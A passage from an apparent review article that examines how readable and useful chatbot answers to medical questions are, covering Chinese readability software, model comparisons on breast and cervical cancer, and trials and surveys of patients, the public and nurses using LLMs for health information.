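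Before scoring the answers, the researchers removed formatting that might identify a model. If this also removed bullets or line breaks, it may have joined list items into long "sentences". They kept the reference lists that models added, and the names and titles in these could also produce long "sentences" full of rare words.

Other results from the hip study make a formatting problem more likely. Doubao's platform score was about the same as Qwen's, and Claude was the hardest to read by that measure. The researchers attribute Doubao's high coefficient to a richer vocabulary and more complex syntax, but in their own table Doubao scored lowest of all six models for both lexical and syntactic richness. A program that read a repetitive list as continuous text would find long sentences with little variety.

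However, Doubao's English answers were also the hardest to read by all four English formulas, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 19 against 12 for ChatGPT. Doubao may really write long sentences, or the same list problem may affect the scores in both languages. In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, a study of high blood pressure in pregnancy, Doubao had the easiest text of five models by Flesch Reading Ease. To find out how much formatting affects the scores, the researchers could recount the sentences in the hip answers, treating every line break as the end of a sentence.

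### Nine scores from AlphaReadabilityChinese

Lei, Wei and Liu designed AlphaReadabilityChinese to measure vocabulary, grammar and meaning. It produces nine separate scores and no overall grade.

| Score | What the software calculates | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness | How varied the words are | Harder |
| Syntactic richness | How varied the grammatical links between words are | Harder |
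| Semantic accuracy (four scores) | Average number of dictionary meanings per noun, per verb, per noun or verb, and per content word | Easier |
| Semantic richness | Share of the text made up of nouns | Harder |
| Semantic clarity | How much the most frequent noun stands out from the others | Easier |
| Semantic noise | How much the noun frequencies contain extreme values | Harder |

The two measures of variety use entropy, a quantity from information theory:

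H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For lexical richness, pᵢ is word i's share of the text. If a text uses four words equally often, H is 2. If one makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, H falls to about 1.36. An answer that always calls a treatment by the same name will therefore look easier than one that switches between synonyms. Entropy also tends to rise with length, because a longer text can include more different words, so short and long answers are hard to compare fairly.

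"Semantic accuracy" refers to the average number of meanings per word, not to whether the medical information is correct. Common words tend to have more meanings than specialized ones, so a high average suggests familiar vocabulary. For example, the verb 打 can mean to hit, to play a sport or to make a phone call, while 来曲唑 means only letrozole.

To test the tool, Lei, Wei and Liu analyzed 12 martial arts novels, six by Jin Yong and six by Gu Long. Eight of the nine scores differed significantly between the two writers, with Jin Yong harder to read on all eight. Together, the nine scores sorted the novels correctly by author. An earlier analysis had also found Gu Long easier to read. No readers took a comprehension test, so the results mainly show that the software can distinguish between two writers. The researchers recommend further testing on texts other than literature.

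The scores have no agreed cutoffs either. *Evaluating the Performance of Five Leading Large Language Models*, which is about infertility, notes that nobody has linked the tool's scores to education levels and that China has no official readability standard based on school grades. The study used the sixth-grade target that the American Medical Association recommends.

When a study uses nine readability scores, different models are likely to do best on different scores. In *Assessing the Quality of AI Responses to Patient Concerns About Axial Spondyloarthritis*, a study of answers about an inflammatory disease of the spine, Kimi did best on three and GPT-4.0 on four. The models did not differ significantly on the other two. These results don't establish which model's answers patients would find easier to read.

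Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* used Flesch-Kincaid for English and lexical richness for Chinese. Flesch-Kincaid gives a school grade, while lexical richness measures variety in vocabulary, so comparing the two scores cannot show whether a chatbot wrote more simply in English or Chinese.

### School grades from the Chinese Readability Index Explorer

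*CRIE* (2016) describes the Chinese Readability Index Explorer, software that extracts 82 features from simplified or traditional Chinese and uses machine learning to estimate a text's level. *Developing Machine Learning and Statistical Tools to Evaluate the Accessibility* lists strokes per character, words per sentence, idioms, conjunctions and the share of difficult words among the features. A word counts as difficult if it is missing from a list of 3,000 common ones.

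The Explorer has the clearest published validation of the three tools. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI* that it assigned the correct level to 72.9% of school textbook passages and 80.8% of natural science texts. The levels reflect the grade a publisher intended a text for, and a child who can read a science textbook may not understand a pathology report.

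*Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* used the Explorer's scale from grade 1 to grade 12. Qwen's answers had a median grade of 7.0, compared with 5.5 to 6.0 for the other four models. Only 7 of Qwen's 30 answers were at primary school level, compared with 20 to 26 for each of the others. The experts also gave Qwen the lowest score for understandability, consistent with the software's grades. Most of the models reached primary school level, perhaps because the researchers had told them to use clear language and no more than 300 characters.

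A single reading grade can hide difficult vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues compared heart disease leaflets written by a hospital team, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. All three sets were at primary school level for the share of simple sentences and the number of personal pronouns, but at high school level for difficult words and word frequency. The software also rates text with more personal pronouns as harder, although addressing the reader as "you" can make instructions clearer.

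A grade also doesn't measure how much a patient has to read. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* compared chatbot answers about a rare disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord. Their average length ranged from 971 characters for Claude to 2,126 for Qwen. DeepSeek's answers had the lowest reading difficulty score but averaged 1,535 characters. A patient exhausted after chemotherapy might prefer Claude's shorter answers even if their sentences are harder.

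### Eight models on breast and cervical cancer

A formula and experts can rank the same models in nearly opposite orders. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* (Saha, Churchill and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small, freely available models, five of them general and three adapted to medicine. The researchers used 4,643 questions in English, about 80% of them from research abstracts and medical exams rather than from patients. Two experts scored 50 answers per model from 1 to 3 without knowing which model had written them.

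| Model | Type | Flesch rank (1 = easiest) | Accuracy | Clarity and empathy | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | General | 8 | 2.92 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Gemma | General | 6 (tied) | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.76 |
| Vicuna | General | 5 | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| Alpaca | General | 2 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| Mistral | General | 4 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| MedAlpaca | Medical | 3 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
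| Meditron | Medical | 6 (tied) | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| BioMistral | Medical | 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

BioMistral's text was the easiest to read by the Flesch formula, but the experts gave it the lowest score for clarity and empathy. Llama 3 got the highest score, although its text was the hardest, above a twelfth-grade level. BioMistral scored exactly 1.18 on nine of the experts' 11 criteria, including ones as different as accuracy and compassion. Many of its answers were probably so poor that the experts gave them the lowest mark for nearly everything. Such answers can still score as easy to read if they use short sentences and easy words.

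Saha and colleagues conclude that general models write better and that medical models write more simply but less safely. The scores only partly support this. Llama 3, Gemma and Vicuna scored much better than the medical models, but Alpaca and Mistral were about level with MedAlpaca. Text from Alpaca, a general model, was also among the easiest to read, and text from the medical model Meditron was among the hardest.

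The safety results depend on the measure. The experts gave all three medical models low scores for avoiding harm, but software that looks for offensive language and gender bias rated MedAlpaca among the least offensive and least biased of all eight models. Gemma did worst on both software measures, although offensive language was rare in every model. The experts' score matters more for a patient, because a polite answer can still give the wrong advice about screening.

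The team also set Llama 3 to choose the most probable token every time, while the other models chose partly at random, which may have contributed to Llama 3's lead. The models are also old, since an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models for Cancer Communication* (2025), appeared in May 2025. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, especially in Chinese, but the conflict between the formula and the experts could occur with any model.

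### What a simpler answer may leave out

The phrase 原位癌 means "carcinoma in situ", literally "cancer in its original place". A doctor may find this short phrase clear because it means that the abnormal cells have not invaded the surrounding tissue, but a newly diagnosed patient may notice only 癌 (cancer) and assume the worst. Memory can also matter. In *Development of a Symptom Self-Management Guide for Older Chinese Americans*, one older person with kidney disease could read a booklet but soon forgot what it said.

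Simplifying an answer can also remove the condition that makes it true. A chatbot might write that women with hormone-receptor-positive breast cancer who have not gone through menopause often take tamoxifen. "Women with breast cancer often take tamoxifen" is shorter and has fewer difficult words, so its difficulty coefficient would be lower, but a woman with triple-negative cancer could think it applies to her. Explaining what HER2 is, on the other hand, can worsen the score because it makes the sentence longer.

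Simplifying scan reports carries a similar risk. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* reviews evidence that simplified reports are easier to read and that patients feel they understand them better, but that some contain factual errors. A simplified breast report still has to give the correct side, the size of the finding, its category and the recommended next step. Changing "left" to "right" would barely affect a readability score, if at all.

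The hip study's Chinese results also suggest that more thorough answers tend to be harder to read. ChatGPT and Claude both scored 64.5 out of 80 on DISCERN, a checklist for information about treatment choices. These were the highest DISCERN scores, but the two models also had the hardest text by the platform score. DeepSeek had the easiest text and scored 56.5 on DISCERN. Across individual answers, however, the researchers found no significant correlation between the two measures. In English, ChatGPT had the easiest text of all six models and a DISCERN score of 65, just below Claude's 66.

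An answer can be thorough without being hard to read. Splitting a 40-word sentence into two 20-word sentences removes no information, and doing this throughout an answer made up of 40-word sentences would lower its difficulty coefficient by about 20 points.

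## Studies with patients, the public and nurses

A correct, readable answer can still fail to help the person who asked. In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the questions, supplied the relevant facts and scored the replies. A patient has to work out which facts matter, understand the reply, perhaps while frightened or tired, and decide whether to act on it.

### The same models with and without people

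In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in a randomized trial led from the University of Oxford. They recruited 1,298 UK adults online and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

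The trial randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
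| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models chose the best action in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. The control group chose the best action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to no more than about 48% of cases.

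On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they were given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The drop between the models' replies and the participants' answers, at least 34 percentage points, was therefore larger than the drop of about 26 points when the models had to work from conversation.

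Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about.

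The later losses occurred when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, so a patient's satisfaction with a chatbot is weak evidence that it helped her decide.

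Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When another LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients and real people also did well on different scenarios.

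The trial took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. They may also be better at asking for missing facts, but they still can't use a symptom that the user doesn't mention. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and none of the ten scenarios was about cancer. A woman with breast cancer already has a diagnosis, cares far more about the answer and can return to the chatbot for weeks. The exact percentages probably don't apply to her, but she could also leave out a detail that would change the advice.

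### Seven-word questions about screening

In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to use ChatGPT, Gemini or the French chatbot Le Chat to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. The typical question was seven words long. Raters checked the replies for the information someone needs to make an informed choice, such as figures for the benefits and harms of screening.

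Without any guidance, participants got replies that earned about 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other. Low scores can reflect missing details rather than errors. A reply to a general question about breast screening may cover several tests without giving the numbers for mammography, and 18 of the 27 points on the stricter checklist depended on that kind of detail.

Half of the participants also received a short reminder to ask about the possible consequences of their options. Their questions were only about one word longer on average, but the replies scored moderately better on both checklists. The reminder accounted for about 4 to 5% of the variation in scores. Still, even when the researchers wrote well-informed questions themselves, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the points.

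### Breast cancer patients who read AI summaries

In a randomized, double-blind trial at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, published on 16 November 2026, patients with breast cancer read prepared summaries instead of asking a chatbot questions. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, publishes plain language summaries of its reviews. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers gave 67 patients the original summaries in Croatian and 66 patients Croatian summaries written by ChatGPT-4o. Patients did not know which version they had. All 133 read about exercise during treatment after surgery and about psychological support.

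None of the patients had metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to distant organs). The trial also excluded women receiving only hormonal treatment, according to its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *effectiveness of original vs ai generated plain language summaries of systematic reviews*. The results are therefore less informative about women who take hormonal drugs for years after their other treatment has ended. ChatGPT generated its summaries from the scientific abstract of each review.

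The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to do what the summary described, rated from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in the decision. They found no significant overall difference between the two versions on any of the five measures.

Because each patient rated both subjects, her two scores were related. The analysis allowed for this with a model of the form

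score = average + version + subject + (version × subject) + patient's own level + chance

The "version × subject" term shows whether the effect of the AI version depended on the subject, which it did for comprehension, intention and confidence. Opposite effects can cancel out. If the AI version scored six points higher on one subject and six points lower on the other, the overall difference would be zero.

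When the researchers compared the versions separately for each subject, patients were significantly more confident in their decision after reading the AI summary on psychological support. Five outcomes and two subjects allow ten such comparisons, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. Greater confidence also benefits patients only if they have understood the evidence.

The researchers added equivalence tests because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the versions were equally good. These tests use a margin, d, below which a difference would be too small to matter. One test checks that the true difference is greater than −d and another that it is less than +d. If both are significant at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −d and +d, and the versions count as equivalent. The versions met this standard for intention, comprehension,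 trust and clarity, but not for confidence.

A trial of this size can support equivalence only within fairly wide limits. If patients' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, the 90% interval would extend about seven points on either side of the measured difference. The researchers also added the equivalence tests after the fact as exploratory analyses, which makes them weaker evidence than tests planned in advance. The trial measured what patients intended to do, not whether they later exercised or sought psychological support.

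The result supports using ChatGPT to draft leaflets much more than asking it for advice. Everyone in the AI group read the same two texts, on subjects chosen by researchers and based on evidence Cochrane had already reviewed. A hospital can have an expert check such a text once and give it to thousands of patients. In a live chat, the patient's question determines what the answer covers, the wording is new each time, and usually nobody checks the answer before she reads it.

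Other studies show why that check matters:

- In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors, 11 of them laypeople, found ChatGPT's summaries more readable than the human ones. About half of the ratings called the level of detail satisfactory, and most of the others called it too superficial.
- In *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, patients found GPT-4's versions of the reports easier to understand, while experts found them less accurate and less complete in clinical and technical detail.
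- Researchers in Munich tested LLM-simplified CT reports in a trial with 200 cancer patients and found clinically relevant errors, according to The ASCO Post.

### Live chat in Chinese trials

Two large Chinese trials, run by overlapping teams and published in January 2026, tested chatbots in live conversations. Both used chatbots built on small OpenAI models and adapted with help from patients and health workers.

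*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 2,069 patients and relatives at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds of them talked to a chatbot called PreA, either alone or with help from staff. PreA asked about their symptoms and medical history and wrote a report for the doctor. The conversations took about three and a half minutes.

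Consultations then lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. The PreA group rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5), although patients usually prefer longer visits than these. They knew they had used a new tool, which may have raised their ratings. Help from staff made no significant difference.

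Doctors rated the PreA reports far more useful than the control reports (3.69 against 1.73), but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The more important finding for patients is that a chatbot can collect the facts by asking, so patients don't have to know in advance what to mention. A specialist still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show how well patients would choose on their own after a chat with PreA.

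*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to use a chatbot better. The 2,113 participants came from 11 provinces, and 59% lived in rural areas. They all consulted the same chatbot, but half first had access to videos of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to start and end a conversation. Raters used the transcripts to score how well participants understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with access to the videos and 2.34 without.

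People aged 40 or older gained twice as much from the videos as younger people (0.76 against 0.38 points), and rural participants gained less than urban ones. Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured, because people who had seen the videos had longer conversations, which gave raters more evidence of understanding. Even with the videos, the average score stayed below the team's target of 3.5, set during development. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better than ordinary care.

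### Trials with cancer patients

Trials of chatbots for people with cancer have mostly measured knowledge and mood. *Artificial intelligence to meet the psychosocial needs of cancer patients*, a review of randomized trials, describes a ChatGPT-based counseling tool that reduced anxiety and depression before chemotherapy. In another trial, a chatbot combined with videos had no overall effect on patients having radiotherapy for breast cancer, though those under 50 became less anxious. Because the overall result was negative, the benefit in this age group needs confirmation in a new trial.

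Shaban, Osman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 122 women with breast cancer in Egypt to standard care with or without a chatbot (*Empowering breast cancer clients through AI chatbots*). Afterward, the chatbot group scored 20.3 out of 25 on a knowledge test and the control group scored 17.9. However, this chatbot followed rules to select material that specialists had approved, so unlike an LLM such as ChatGPT, it could not invent an answer. The control group also received no extra teaching, and a good leaflet might have raised their scores too.

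None of these trials measured whether women with breast cancer make better decisions after asking Doubao, DeepSeek or Qwen.

### Who checks the advice and who follows it

For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 about the health information they had found online in the past year. Only 69 participants lived in the United States, where the researchers work. Nearly all participants had used search engines, and 63 had used chatbots.

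| Source | People who used it | Checked the information elsewhere | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

In Yun and Bickmore's study, 30 people followed a chatbot's advice and only 12 checked what it told them, so at least 18 followed advice without checking it. This suggests that people treated chatbots less cautiously than search engines, although Yun and Bickmore suggest the opposite because fewer people followed chatbots' advice. Those who didn't check may have been asking about low-risk matters, since a third of chatbot users asked about diet and a third about fitness. Those who checked mostly used Google or medical websites. None listed asking a doctor, which was the most common way to check information from a search engine.

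The study had only 63 chatbot users, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 11 to 30% for checking and 36 to 60% for following. The participants were paid online workers who mainly used English, and are probably more comfortable with technology than most patients. Chinese women in their sixties newly diagnosed with cancer may behave quite differently.

*Preparedness for generative AI adoption among Chinese cancer survivors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 876 people in Sichuan who had had cancer. About 41% had already used generative AI, which includes chatbots. More were willing to have it explain a test report (56.1%) than to ask it for advice about symptoms (40.3%), even when the advice came with prompts to see a doctor. People over 60 were less prepared to use it than those aged 18 to 45.

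Wang and colleagues recruited participants through clinics, patient groups on the messaging app WeChat and referrals from other patients, and everyone answered online. The sample of 876 gives a margin of error of only about three percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for people the survey couldn't reach. If the survey could reach only 70% of survivors and the rest had never used AI, the true share of users would be about 28% instead of 41%.

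### What nurses see

Nurses do much of the explaining in Chinese hospitals. Tang and Xie (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a hospital for blood diseases between December 2025 and March 2026 about using an LLM to help educate patients. The nurses found that the LLM made information more consistent and faster to deliver. But they had to supervise it for safety, which changed their work, and they felt they needed more professional knowledge.

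The nurses thought that patients could benefit from easier access to specialized information, but that some would struggle because they knew little about health or had hardly used such tools. Sixteen interviews at one specialist hospital can reveal problems that a survey might not cover, but they cannot show how common those problems are on a breast cancer ward. The interviews recorded the nurses' impressions of efficiency, so they do not show how much of the time saved went into checking the LLM's work.
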